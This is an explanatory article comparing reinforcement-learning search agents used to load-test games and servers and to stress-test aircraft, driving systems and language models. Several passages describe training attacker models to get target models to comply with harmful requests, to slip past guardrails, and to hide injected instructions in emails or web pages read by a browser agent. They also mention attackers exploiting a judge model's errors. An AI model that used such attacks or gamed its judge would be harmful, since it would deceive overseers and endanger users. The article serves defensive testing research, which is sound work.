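# Reinforcement learning as a search for worst-case inputs: load testing of games and adversarial testing of AI models

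## How an agent learns to search for bad inputs

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions and receives a score, and training shifts it towards the actions that scored higher. Engineers mostly use the method to build programs that perform a task well, such as playing chess or solving mathematics problems. A tester can instead raise the agent's score whenever another system does badly, so that the agent learns to find inputs that cause problems for that system.

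Game testers and AI developers both train agents to search for bad inputs. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to drive a kart around a track in SuperTuxKart, an open-source 3D racing game, and rewarded it for reaching spots where the game took unusually long to draw the picture. This is a form of load testing, which checks whether software maintains acceptable speed and resource use under demanding conditions. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompts that get a second language model to go along with harmful requests. AI developers call this red teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs that make an AI system fail or misbehave. The kart driver and the prompt writer are search agents, and their targets are the racing game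 and the second language model.

### The loop

Both set-ups follow the same cycle. The search agent acts, the target responds, an instrument scores the response, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent. In the kart case, a neural network takes in the last few screenshots and picks a driving action, the game carries it out, and a timer records how long the next four frames take to render. The agent gets a bonus if they render slowly. In the prompt case, the attacking model reads a harmful objective and the conversation so far, then writes the next message. The target answers, and a third model grades the answer between 0 and 1.

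The state is the information the agent has when it makes a choice, and each choice is an action. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. In both cases the policy is a neural network, so learning means changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. An episode is one run from a fresh start to a stopping point. The reward is the number the agent is trained to maximise. An oracle, a term from software testing, is whatever determines whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure.

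| Term | Kart driver | Prompt writer |
|---|---|---|
| State | Four consecutive screenshots, small and in greyscale | The attack instructions, the harmful objective and the conversation so far |
| Action | A driving command such as throttle or brake | The next message to the target |
| Policy | A network that starts from random weights | A language model that can already write |
| Episode | One lap, or 90 seconds if the kart has not finished by then | A fixed maximum number of turns, or fewer if an attack succeeds early |
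| Reward | Points for progress along the track, plus points for slow rendering | A grade for the target's answer, plus a grade for the prompt itself |
| Oracle | A limit on rendering time | A judge model working from a written rubric |

The reward overlaps with the oracle, but it also includes points that don't indicate a failure in the target. The kart-driving agent earns points for progress even where the game runs smoothly, because an agent that cannot drive never sees most of the track. Bullwinkel and colleagues grade the prompt as well as the answer, because grading the answer alone gives the attacker no direct feedback on the prompts it writes.

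The oracle is usually the hardest part of a test to build because, as Mughal and Bilal (2026) explain in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, nobody knows the right output of most real programs in advance, and working it out by hand takes a lot of work. A timer avoids much of this difficulty, although somebody still has to choose the limit. A few lines of code can also check some simple requirements on a language model, for example by detecting whether a reply contains a social security number. Deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, and developers increasingly use another language model to make that decision.

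This difference divides the rewards into two kinds. A degradation reward rises as a measured property of the target, such as rendering time, gets worse. The agent receives a judged-failure reward when a rule, a classifier or another model flags the target's output as breaking a stated requirement. Researchers have also tried other objectives, including regret, which is the gap between the best result achievable on an input and the target's result on it.

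### Learning what each action is worth

The kart driver learns through a deep Q-network, a design that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network takes the screenshots as input and returns a number, called a Q-value, for each available action. The Q-value is a prediction of the total reward still to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

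The predictions start out as noise, and the network improves them by checking each one against the next. Suppose it predicts 25 for pressing the throttle. The agent presses it and receives a reward of 2, and in the new state the best action has a predicted value of 30. If each step of delay cuts a reward's worth by a tenth, the throttle should have been worth 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. Training nudges the weights so that next time the prediction comes out closer to 29. In symbols, the value to aim for is

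r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount for delay, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Over many repetitions the value of a slow-rendering corner spreads backwards along the road that leads to it. The agent will then drive through an uneventful stretch of track to get there.

Two additions make this work in practice. First, the agent sometimes acts at random, because if it always took the action it rates highest, it would never learn about the others. Mnih and colleagues began with entirely random actions and lowered the random share to one action in ten over the first million frames. Second, they stored past steps in a memory and trained the network on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are so similar that learning from them in order can make training unstable.

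Q-learning, the older method behind these networks, needs no description of how the software under test works, only the chance to interact with it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason for the method's popularity in black-box testing, along with its simplicity. However, Q-learning depends on a short list of possible actions. The Atari games offered between 4 and 18 actions, but no network can have a separate output for every message somebody might type to a chatbot.

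### Comparing attempts within a group

Language-model attackers therefore usually learn by adjusting the policy directly. The attacker writes a prompt and receives a reward, and training makes the words of that prompt more or less probable. The algorithm needs a baseline to judge whether a reward is good, because a reward of 0.4 is excellent against a target that nearly always refuses and poor against one that nearly always complies.

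In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another. They used an actor-critic method, which also trains a critic to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and instead compares several of the agent's attempts at the same objective. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the model being trained, so dropping it considerably reduces the computing resources needed for training.

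Take four attempts at one objective, of which only the first succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. Their standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, and the result is the attempt's advantage:

- for the success, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73
- for each failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

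Training then raises the probability of every word in the successful prompt in proportion to 1.73, and lowers that of the words in the other three in proportion to 0.58. The usual recipe also penalises the policy for drifting too far from its starting model.

If all four attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, and so are every difference from the mean and the standard deviation. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which implementations such as Bullwinkel and colleagues' set to zero, so the policy doesn't change. The same happens if all four attempts succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved the general rule for all-or-nothing rewards. With k successes in G attempts, the update is a contrast between the successful and the failed attempts multiplied by the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. This multiplier peaks at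 0.5 when half the attempts succeed and is zero when all succeed or all fail.

Bay and Yearick wrote about models that learn to solve mathematics problems, but the arithmetic also applies to searching for rare failures, where a more robust target gives the search agent less to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, and such a group contains no information for the agent. With one success in twenty attempts, this happens in 81% of groups of four and 54% of groups of twelve. With one success in a thousand, it happens in about 99% of groups of twelve.

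One response, proposed in *DAPO* (2025), is to discard such groups and sample more until the batch is full. This keeps empty groups from diluting the update, but the extra attempts still have to be run. Another is to grade attempts on a scale, so that a partial success scores higher than an outright refusal. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, do this in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. Their targets are guardrails, the filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Each round, they make twelve attempts at each of four attack goals.

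Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, rewards of 0.01, 0, 0, 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. A trivial difference in the judge's score therefore affects training as much as a complete success. Liu and colleagues add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, which can keep the agent from learning from noise in the grading instead of real failures. The advantage for a complete success then falls from 1.73 to about 1.41, while the advantage for the trivial difference falls to 0.07.

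### Why train an agent at all

A tester could try inputs at random instead of using reinforcement learning. This works for common failures but poorly for rare ones, because an input is often a long sequence of choices. Five possible actions at each of a hundred steps make about 10^70 sequences. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers the testing of aircraft, cars and robots, describes random search as inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. A search needs some signal that it is getting closer to a failure, and the reward can provide one.

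A tester who can compute how a small change in the input would change the target's output can follow that gradient to a bad input without training an agent. This requires access to the target's internals, and every step from input to score has to be smooth, which is not true of a racing game's rendering time. Language models do have gradients, but Perez and colleagues point out that gradient search over text tends to produce nonsense, and they wanted failures that ordinary users might run into. Their method also had to work with classifiers and targets that expose only their outputs. OpenAI can inspect its own models, yet its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the company's browser agent, a model that clicks and types on a user's behalf. The attacker hides instructions in emails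 or web pages that the agent will read. Success may come only after many steps, and the company chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle delayed, infrequent rewards.

Finding some bugs also takes skill. Tufano and colleagues describe a bug that appears only when a kart crosses the finish line. An agent pressing buttons at random will not complete the lap, however long it runs, so testing the end of the track requires an agent that can drive. This argument applies only partly to language models, which can write fluent questions before any reinforcement learning. Sampling from an attacker without this training is a much stronger baseline than pressing random buttons. Perez and colleagues start with sampling and add learning once some of the questions have caused failures. The attacker may still have to learn how to build up a conversation over several turns and adapt to each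 refusal.

None of these methods can certify that a target is sound. Corso and colleagues distinguish finding a failure from estimating how often failures would happen in use, and rewarding an agent for failures helps with the first. An agent that searches for bad inputs tries them far more often than the public would, so its success rate doesn't predict how often the target would fail for them. If the agent finds no failures, the target may be sound, or the agent may have had too little to learn from.

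### What "testing a deployed system" can mean

Testing a deployed system with a search agent can mean any of three arrangements, and which one is used affects the value of a finding.

The most common setup is a frozen copy. The tester runs a fixed version of the target away from its users, and only the search agent changes. The kart game runs this way, and its software wrapper pauses the game between steps while the agent computes its next move. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise freeze the target whenever they train the attacker alone. A frozen copy lets the tester repeat an episode, and a given input keeps roughly the same reward throughout training. However, the copy may differ from what people use. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), on automated testing of the ice hockey game EA SPORTS NHL 26, used a pre-release development version with rendering cut to a minimum to save time.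 That is harmless when the aim is to find unfair ways of scoring goals, but a search for slow frames on the same copy would measure different rendering from what players see.

A simulator can replace part of the target's surroundings or the whole encounter. Corso and colleagues describe using one where real-world testing would be too dangerous. OpenAI's attacker also uses one. The attacker proposes a malicious text, and the simulator predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the text and tries again before committing to a final version. OpenAI describes the purpose as finding attacks on agents in production, but these trials are simulated, so how far the results apply to real agents depends on how faithful the simulation is.

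The last option is to search on the live service itself, with its real filters, traffic and users. Findings then apply directly to the service, but the search is hardest to run. An agent that slows a live service slows it for everybody, and one that misdirects a live assistant may cause it to send a real email. The operator may also update the service during training, so that earlier rewards no longer reflect how it behaves. Liu and colleagues work with something close to a live service, which they call a production-adjacent guardrail, and have to allow for breakdowns. When the guardrail is unavailable, its failure to block an attack can look like a successful attack. They score an empty response as if the target had complied perfectly with its policy, then leave that episode out of training.

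## Load-testing experiments on games and servers

Tufano and colleagues call their method RELINE, short for "reinforcement learning for load testing games". They knew of no earlier automated method for load testing video games. Some studios had tools that showed which parts of a scene slowed the game down, but someone still had to play the game to reach the scene.

The reward for each step is the sum

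r = rg + rp,

where rg is a game reward for playing well and rp is a performance reward for slow rendering. Both have to suit the game. A 1% drop in frame rate hardly matters in a role-playing game, but it could cost the player a fight in an action game. At the end, the developer receives a list of slow places, with videos of the play that led to them.

### Planted slowdowns in two simple games

Tufano and colleagues first planted faults in two simple games, so they knew what there was to find. In CartPole, the player moves a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and loses if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far. They put one fault on each side of the starting position, the same short distance away. In MsPacman, a version of Pac-Man, they put a fault at each of four gates in the maze. Each fault appears only the first time the agent reaches it in an episode,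 much as a game might load heavy resources when a player enters a new area.

Real delays would have slowed training, so none of these faults slowed the game down. Instead, the software gave the agent 50 points for entering a marked area. Keeping the pole up for one more step earned 1 point, as did eating a dot in MsPacman.

Tufano and colleagues compared RELINE with an agent trained only to play, which never received the 50 points, and an agent that pressed buttons at random. The trained agents used a deep Q-network in MsPacman and a simpler technique, the cross-entropy method, in CartPole. In the cross-entropy method, the agent plays 16 episodes and then updates its network using only the 11 with the highest scores. Tufano and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind and had each play another 1,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of those episodes in which an agent found the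 faults.

| Faults found within one episode | RELINE | Play-only agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: at least 1 of 2 | 965 | 715 | 12 |
| CartPole: both | 102 | 5 | 0 |
| MsPacman: at least 1 of 4 | 971 | 700 | 24 |
| MsPacman: at least 2 | 966 | 356 | 17 |
| MsPacman: at least 3 | 914 | 114 | 1 |
| MsPacman: all 4 | 879 | 25 | 1 |

The play-only agent often ran into one fault because ordinary play led it there, but finding every fault in the same episode usually required a reward for finding faults. RELINE found all four MsPacman faults in 879 of 1,000 episodes, compared with 25 for the play-only agent and 1 for the random agent.

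RELINE performed much worse at finding both CartPole faults, and its ten agents varied widely, with a median of 47 episodes and a standard deviation of 177. Tufano and colleagues found that even a person struggles to move the cart to one side and then cross to the other without dropping the pole. The scoring may also have discouraged the agent from trying. In an episode of up to 1,000 steps, an agent with 900 steps left would risk 900 points to gain another 50, which is worthwhile only if the crossing fails less than about 5% of the time.

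The experiment shows that the agent will take detours to reach places that earn points, but it is a weak test of whether the agent can find faults. The signal had no noise, and the faults were in the same places during training and the count. The table therefore measures how reliably an agent returns to faults it has already been rewarded for. A tester only has to see a fault once, and the play-only agent reached all four gates in about 25 of its 1,000 episodes, so timing those episodes would have revealed every fault too.

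### Rewarding slow frames in SuperTuxKart

SuperTuxKart was a harder test because it had no planted faults. The agent had to find places where the game really did render slowly.

An agent rewarded only for finishing fast would have taken too long to train, so Tufano and colleagues rewarded progress along the track. The game provides the distance the kart has travelled and its distance from the centre line. The game reward is −1 if the kart is more than 20 units from the centre, roughly twice the distance to the edge of the road. Otherwise it equals the distance gained since the last step, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 10.

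The performance reward is

rp = 10 if |x| ≤ 20 and the next four frames take longer than t milliseconds, and 0 otherwise.

RELINE gets no reward for slow frames far from the road, because real players seldom go there. The play-only agent gets a fixed 1,000 points for finishing the lap, while RELINE gets ten times the performance reward it has collected on the way.

Suppose the agent hits 20 slow steps in an episode. It earns 10 points for each as it happens, or 200 in total, plus a bonus of 10 × 200 = 2,000 if it crosses the finish line. If it finishes without hitting any slow steps, it gets no bonus. Ignoring the discount for delay, each slow step in a completed lap is worth 110 points, whereas a step of fast driving is worth at most 10.

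This reward is the same whether the frames take slightly longer than t or three times as long, so the agent has no incentive to look for the worst slowdowns. Twenty slow steps at one corner also earn as much as one slow step at each of twenty corners, which is one reason such agents keep returning to the same places.

### Separating slow scenes from timing noise

Rendering time depends on the machine as well as the game. If another program is using the processor, even an easy scene can render slowly. Tufano and colleagues therefore ran everything on one server, with no other jobs except the operating system's, and gave the test the highest priority available. The game pauses between steps, so the time the agent takes to choose an action does not count as rendering time.

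To set t, they had the trained play-only agent drive for 300 episodes and recorded 48,825 rendering times. They set t to the mean plus five standard deviations, a convention known as the five-sigma rule. They assumed that the times follow a normal distribution, in which case chance alone would push only about one measurement in 3.5 million above t.

Updating the agent's network during training puts extra load on the graphics processor, so the same scene takes longer to render. Without a correction, the agent could have earned points for delays that its own training caused. Tufano and colleagues measured this extra load over 100 warm-up episodes, with the full training process running but the experienced play-only agent choosing the actions. They used the experienced agent because a beginner would have stayed near the start, and its times would not have been comparable with those from full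 laps. They compared the first and third quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the measurements, with those from the earlier 300 episodes. They then added the larger difference to the threshold, which brought t to 18.36 milliseconds for four frames.

Tufano and colleagues replayed the same actions 300 times to check that their measurements were repeatable. If the scenes cause the slow frames, those frames should appear at the same points in every replay. They compared each pair of replays using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of measurements have the same ranking from fastest to slowest. The median was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.77, which is good evidence that some parts of the track really are slower than others.

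However, a correlation of rankings cannot detect a slowdown that affects a whole run. If one replay ran 10% slower throughout, its ranking would stay the same, but more of its steps would exceed a fixed limit of 18.36 milliseconds. Tufano and colleagues partly dealt with this by reporting a point as slow only if it exceeded the limit on more than half of the agent's visits. This rule works well for points with many visits, but as they describe it, it sets no minimum number of visits, so a point visited once could qualify on a single slow reading. The rule also applies only to the final list, and during training one slow reading earns the agent the 10 points.

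Recording rendering times after every step slowed RELINE's training. It took about 30 hours to train for 2,300 episodes, while the play-only agent took 3 hours for the same number. The work could not be spread over several machines because the measurements had to come from identical conditions. Trying out a new reward took at least a week, including the programming and analysis.

### What the agents found

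After training, each agent played 1,000 more episodes. A "point" in these results is a pair of coordinates on the track.

| | RELINE | Play-only agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow points found | 173 | 33 | 90 |
| Average visits to each slow point | 89 | 210 | 829 |
| Median share of visits that were slow | 99% | 94% | 76% |
| Median time for four frames at slow points | 24.54 ms | 21.69 ms | 19.39 ms |
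| Longest time for four frames | 65.92 ms | 44.81 ms | 50.73 ms |

RELINE found five times as many slow points as the play-only agent, and they tended to be slower. Surprisingly, the random agent found 90 slow points even though it could not drive. They were all near the starting line, and many were well off the road. A random player soon loses in MsPacman, but in SuperTuxKart it can wander for the full 90 seconds. Over 1,000 episodes, the random agent covered one small area very thoroughly, including ground where players rarely go, so we can infer little about the rest of the track from its total.

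The lists from RELINE and the play-only agent have only 14 points in common. Tufano and colleagues emphasise that RELINE found 159 points that the play-only agent missed, while the play-only agent found just 19 that RELINE missed. But those 19 are more than half of the play-only agent's 33 points, and a driver trying to finish the lap would reach them. A tester would therefore do better to run both agents than to replace one with the other.

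Some of the 173 points may come from the same defect, because neighbouring coordinates can be slow for the same reason and the count doesn't group them by cause. One cause Tufano and colleagues identify is a collision with a sheep.

The slow points RELINE found also cluster near the start and end of the lap. The middle of the track may have fewer of them, since the play-only agent found only one there. Or training may have steered the agent towards the two ends. An untrained agent moves almost at random, so it first encounters slow frames around the starting line, and it can keep returning there for more reward. A good driver finishes in about 70 seconds, with 20 seconds to spare. Because the finishing bonus multiplies all the reward collected so far, the agent has reason to spend that time looking for slow frames before it crosses the line. Tufano and colleagues said that only further training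 runs, possibly with a different reward, could show which explanation is right. The large differences between the ten CartPole agents are another reason to repeat the experiment, because a second kart agent might have found different slow points.

### Whether players would notice

A limit of 18.36 milliseconds for four frames is about 218 frames per second, which Tufano and colleagues call more than enough for any human player. They used a powerful server and the lowest graphics settings, and they expected the equivalent figure under normal conditions to be much lower. Even the slowest step that RELINE found averaged 60.7 frames per second.

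Some players may notice such differences. In *Impact of Frametime Spikes on Performance and Quality of Experience*, Tokey, Boudaoud and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier study of a shooting game, in which players' performance did not improve significantly above 60 frames per second, but players noticed and enjoyed higher rates up to 500. They also cite research in which variations of a few milliseconds made a game feel less smooth without making people play worse.

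In their new experiment, Tokey and colleagues had 31 people play a 2D platform game at 60 frames per second while the software held up individual frames for 75, 150 or 225 milliseconds. The 75-millisecond pauses did not significantly reduce the players' success, but the longer ones did. Players rated smoothness just under 4 out of 5 at 75 milliseconds, and their ratings fell steadily as the pauses grew longer, so Tokey and colleagues advise developers to keep pauses below about 50 milliseconds. RELINE's typical slow step took 24.54 milliseconds for all four frames together, well within that limit. Its slowest step took 65.92 milliseconds and could exceed the limit only if most of the delay fell on a single frame. The comparison is rough, because Tokey and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to games with continuous steering, such as racing games.

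The same experiment suggests that a better reward would depend on what the player is doing when the game slows down. Longer pauses clearly hurt players who were jumping across a small gap onto a medium-sized platform, but made almost no difference when they were collecting a steadily moving item. RELINE's agent gets the same 10 points for a slow frame on an empty straight as for one in the middle of a difficult turn.

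An ordinary player's computer may not slow down in the same places. Tufano and colleagues switched off dynamic lighting, shadows and anti-aliasing (the smoothing of jagged edges) to speed up rendering, and used a wrapped version of the game that lacked the latest updates. They accept that the slow points may be irrelevant in the original game or at other graphics settings. Their search worked on one track of one game, but there is no evidence that it found problems players would care about.

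### Later work on slow games

No follow-up published from 2023 to 2026 appears to train an agent to look for slow frames. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a broad survey, cites only RELINE when it discusses testing frame rate. Newer game-testing agents have concentrated on other faults. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), for example, reports results on crashes, hangs and logic errors for TITAN, a testing agent built on a language model.

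The closest later project, *Automatic Identification of Game Stuttering via Gameplay Videos Analysis*, shares three authors with RELINE. Guglielmi, Bavota and colleagues look for stuttering in videos that players have posted online, rather than training a search agent. Their software, HASTE, finds the part of the picture that shows the game and checks whether consecutive frames are almost identical. It found 71% of the stuttering events in their test videos, and 89% of the events it reported were real. They argue that developers cannot test every possible interaction before release, such as many players gathering in one area.

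Guglielmi and colleagues also surveyed 26 people with game development experience. Of these, 62% used telemetry, meaning data sent back from running games, to detect stuttering. They gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5 for detecting stuttering and 3.5 for helping to reproduce it. Some said telemetry gives too little information to pinpoint the cause, and one said stuttering sometimes depends on the hardware, which makes it hard to reproduce without the player's exact set-up. A search agent that records its actions could help with reproduction, but it would still have to run on the right hardware.

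### Slowing servers down

Outside games, researchers have used search agents to overload business software and websites. *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation* (Fontes and Gay, 2022) reviews 124 publications and finds that reinforcement learning is the most common kind of machine learning in performance testing. It also finds that researchers generally evaluate these agents using measures tied to the reward, and that the field relies too heavily on simple examples. RELINE's planted-fault experiment is a simple example, and its measure is tied to the reward because the agent earns 50 points for every fault counted.

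Moghadam, Saadatmand and colleagues (2019), in *An Autonomous Performance Testing Framework using Self-Adaptive Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning*, built SaFReL, an agent that slows a program down by cutting its processing power, memory or disk space in small steps. It stops when the response time passes a breaking point, which they set at 1.5 times the required response time. The agent learns through Q-learning, with fuzzy logic added so that a measurement can belong to more than one category. For example, a response time can count as partly "normal" and partly "high".

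SaFReL's reward combines two quantities:

R = βU_r + (1 − β)U_E.

U_r measures how far the response time exceeds the requirement. It is 0 while the program meets the requirement and reaches 1 at the breaking point. For a program with a requirement of 1,000 milliseconds and a breaking point of 1,500, a response time of 1,250 gives 0.5. U_E measures how heavily the program is using its resources compared with the start, with more weight on the resources it depends on most. β sets the balance between U_r and U_E. Unlike RELINE's all-or-nothing 10 points, this reward rises as the program gets closer to failing, so the agent gets feedback on its progress before a failure occurs.

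Moghadam and colleagues tested SaFReL only on simulated programs. Their simulator calculates a program's speed from the share of each resource it has left. If a program depends only on processing power, halving that power doubles the response time. The simulator has no timing noise, and every cut to a resource the program needs brings it closer to the breaking point. Almost any persistent tester will therefore reach that point eventually, so the agent can only do better by reaching it in fewer steps.

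Learning on one program saved SaFReL steps on later programs when they were similar. It needed an average of 7 steps on 50 variants of programs that rely mainly on the processor, while random cuts took 12. On a mixture of programs, an agent that only reused its earlier experience took 17 or 18 steps, compared with 16 for random cuts. Moghadam and colleagues reduced this to 11 by having the agent experiment more whenever a new program differed from the previous one. These averages exclude the initial training of 100 episodes, which would take about 700 steps even at the final rate of 7 per episode. Saving 5 steps on each of 50 programs recovers only 250 of them. However, performance began to level off after about ten episodes, so a shorter training period might have saved more steps than it used.

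*Performance Testing Using a Smart Reinforcement Learning-Driven Test Agent* (Moghadam, Hamidi and colleagues, 2021) tests a working online shop with an agent named RELOAD, which is designed to overload the shop by adding simulated users. At each step, the agent picks one of 11 kinds of transaction, such as logging in, adding a product to the cart or going to the payment page. It then increases the number of users doing that transaction by a third. The test ends when the average response time exceeds 1,500 milliseconds or when more than 20% of responses are errors.

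The reward is

R = (response time / 1,500 ms)² + (error rate / 20%)².

A response time of 750 milliseconds with 10% errors gives a reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the response time doubles to 1,500 milliseconds and the error rate stays the same, the reward rises to 1.25. Because the response-time term is squared, each further delay of the same length adds more to the reward than the last. The error term is useful because an overloaded server can return error messages quickly, so response time alone might make a failing shop look healthy.

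Enough users will overload any online shop, so Moghadam and colleagues measured how few RELOAD needed to do it. The reward formula has no term for the number of users, which makes this measure more independent of the reward than RELINE's count of planted faults. The agent reduces the number of users only indirectly, by learning which transactions strain the shop most. Once trained, it needed 30–34% fewer users than a standard test that increased all transactions together, and 17–20% fewer than a test that chose transactions at random.

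Moghadam and colleagues then raised the limits in ten further tests, up to 2,500 milliseconds and 30% errors, and let RELOAD reuse what it had learned. It needed 48 to 62 users, compared with 55 to 68 for random choices and 55 to 99 for the standard test. On average, it needed 13% fewer users than random choices and 25% fewer than the standard test. RELOAD took about 30 episodes to learn this, each a complete overload test, so the reduction matters mainly to a team that tests the same shop repeatedly, for instance after every update.

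## What different rewards ask the search to find

Many inputs make a target perform badly, and the reward determines which of them a search agent learns to produce. Some, such as a crowd large enough to overload any online shop, reveal no weakness specific to the target.

To compare the possible rewards, let x be an input, which may be a whole sequence of events, and let u(x) be the target's score on x. Let u*(x) be the best score any system could achieve on x, and let p(x) be the probability that x occurs in normal use.

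### One target and three bad scenarios

A hypothetical program chooses the picture quality of a video stream and earns a score from 0 to 100 for each session. In scenario A, the connection is almost completely down. In scenario B, the connection is good, but an unusual pattern of short interruptions makes the program drop to very low quality. In scenario C, the connection has ordinary evening congestion, which the program handles a little too cautiously.

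| | A: outage | B: avoidable collapse | C: common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's score, u(x) | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Best possible score, u*(x) | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Probability, p(x) | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Raw loss, 100 − u(x) | **100** | 70 | 40 |
| Regret, u*(x) − u(x) | 5 | **60** | 20 |
| Probability × regret | 0.005 | 0.006 | **0.2** |

An agent rewarded for raw loss learns to produce the outage. This gives the developer little to improve, because even a perfect program would score only 5 during the outage. An agent rewarded for regret learns to produce B, where the program scores 60 points less than it could. If the reward is regret multiplied by probability, the agent learns to produce C. A perfect fix for C would add 0.2 points to the average session, about 33 times as much as a perfect fix for B.

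A threshold reward gives the agent a fixed amount whenever the loss exceeds a limit t. If t is 50, A and B give the same reward, and the agent will probably settle on whichever is easier to reach. RELINE's reward for slow frames near the road works this way.

These rewards also differ in what the tester has to know. For raw loss, the tester only has to measure the target. Likelihood requires a model of normal use, and regret requires the best achievable score, which is rarely known. This helps explain why raw loss and thresholds are common in load testing, even though likelihood and regret would often be more useful.

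### Breaking a stated requirement

A tester can also write a rule that the target must follow and reward the agent for finding inputs that make the target break it. In the example, the rule "score at least 50" counts A and B as failures. Adding "whenever 50 is achievable" leaves only B. The longer rule excludes hopeless inputs, as regret does, but the tester only has to know whether 50 points were achievable, not the exact best score.

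Corso and colleagues describe how to turn such a rule into a graded score. Their example is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either distance alone is enough for safety, so the margin at any moment is the larger of

(horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100).

Aircraft 200 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically have a margin of 50. If the vertical distance falls to 60 feet, the margin is −40 and they have broken the rule. An encounter's robustness score is its smallest margin at any moment. An agent rewarded for low robustness gets feedback as the aircraft approach each other, well before a failure.

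Corso and colleagues point out that the grading can mislead the agent when the quantities differ greatly in size. Aircraft 5,000 feet apart horizontally have a margin of 4,500 whether their altitudes differ by 1,000 feet or are the same. The agent therefore gets no credit at that distance for bringing them to the same altitude, although a collision requires it.

Many requirements for language models have no such margin. A reply either contains someone's social security number or it doesn't. A judge model can give a graded score instead, but the agent may then learn to exploit the judge's errors.

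Requirements can restrict the tester as well as the target. In *GOOSE*, Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to plan the path of another vehicle near a simulated self-driving car, in situations based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping. In one test, the other vehicle has to brake in front of the car. The specification sets a distance between the two and limits the other vehicle's acceleration and steering. The agent loses a point at every step until the scenario meets the specification, so it learns to get there quickly. Ransiek and colleagues warn that agents trained only to cause collisions may create unrealistic situations that the car could not handle.

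### Weighting failures by how likely they are

Another way to avoid absurd scenarios is to penalize them. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. They argue that some failure can almost always be reached, for example when an oncoming car swerves into your lane at the last moment. We therefore learn little about a self-driving car from knowing only that it can fail.

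Their agent controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. Its reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance x in the current state s.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus, R_E.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses d, the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from a failure.

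The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while the probability of a sequence is the product of its steps' probabilities. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the agent with the highest total has found the most likely path. The miss distance guides the agent towards failures before it has found one.

The bonus and the miss distance have to be large enough to outweigh the likelihood term. Suppose the streaming program fails if it scores below 50, and the bonus is 0. The logarithms of the three probabilities are −6.9 for A, −9.2 for B and −4.6 for C. C misses failure by 10 points, so its total is −14.6, and A has the highest total at −6.9. If the tester counted each point of miss distance as only a tenth, C's total would be −5.6, and the agent would learn to choose C even though the program doesn't fail on it.

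Once the agent has found a failure, it earns no extra reward for making that failure worse. Lee and colleagues treat all failures as equal and use the remaining effort to search for more likely ones. This suits mid-air collisions better than slow frames or poor answers, which vary widely in severity.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The search ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction, and that pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. The 18% rate doesn't measure the risk in service, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead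 to trouble.

The ranking of failures is only as reliable as the probability model. In several of the collisions, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction and then obeyed it, which Lee and colleagues say pilots do not normally do. Their simulated pilot keeps following an intended path for the first five seconds, and the probabilities for that path come from a model of ordinary flight. The search therefore received no extra penalty for a move that contradicted the instruction.

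The most likely single path can also belong to a less likely kind of failure. A path with a probability of 0.001 scores higher than any of a thousand paths to another kind of failure with a probability of 0.00001 each, although together those thousand are ten times as likely. This matters for text, where any exact wording of a long prompt is very improbable even if many people ask the same question in their own words.

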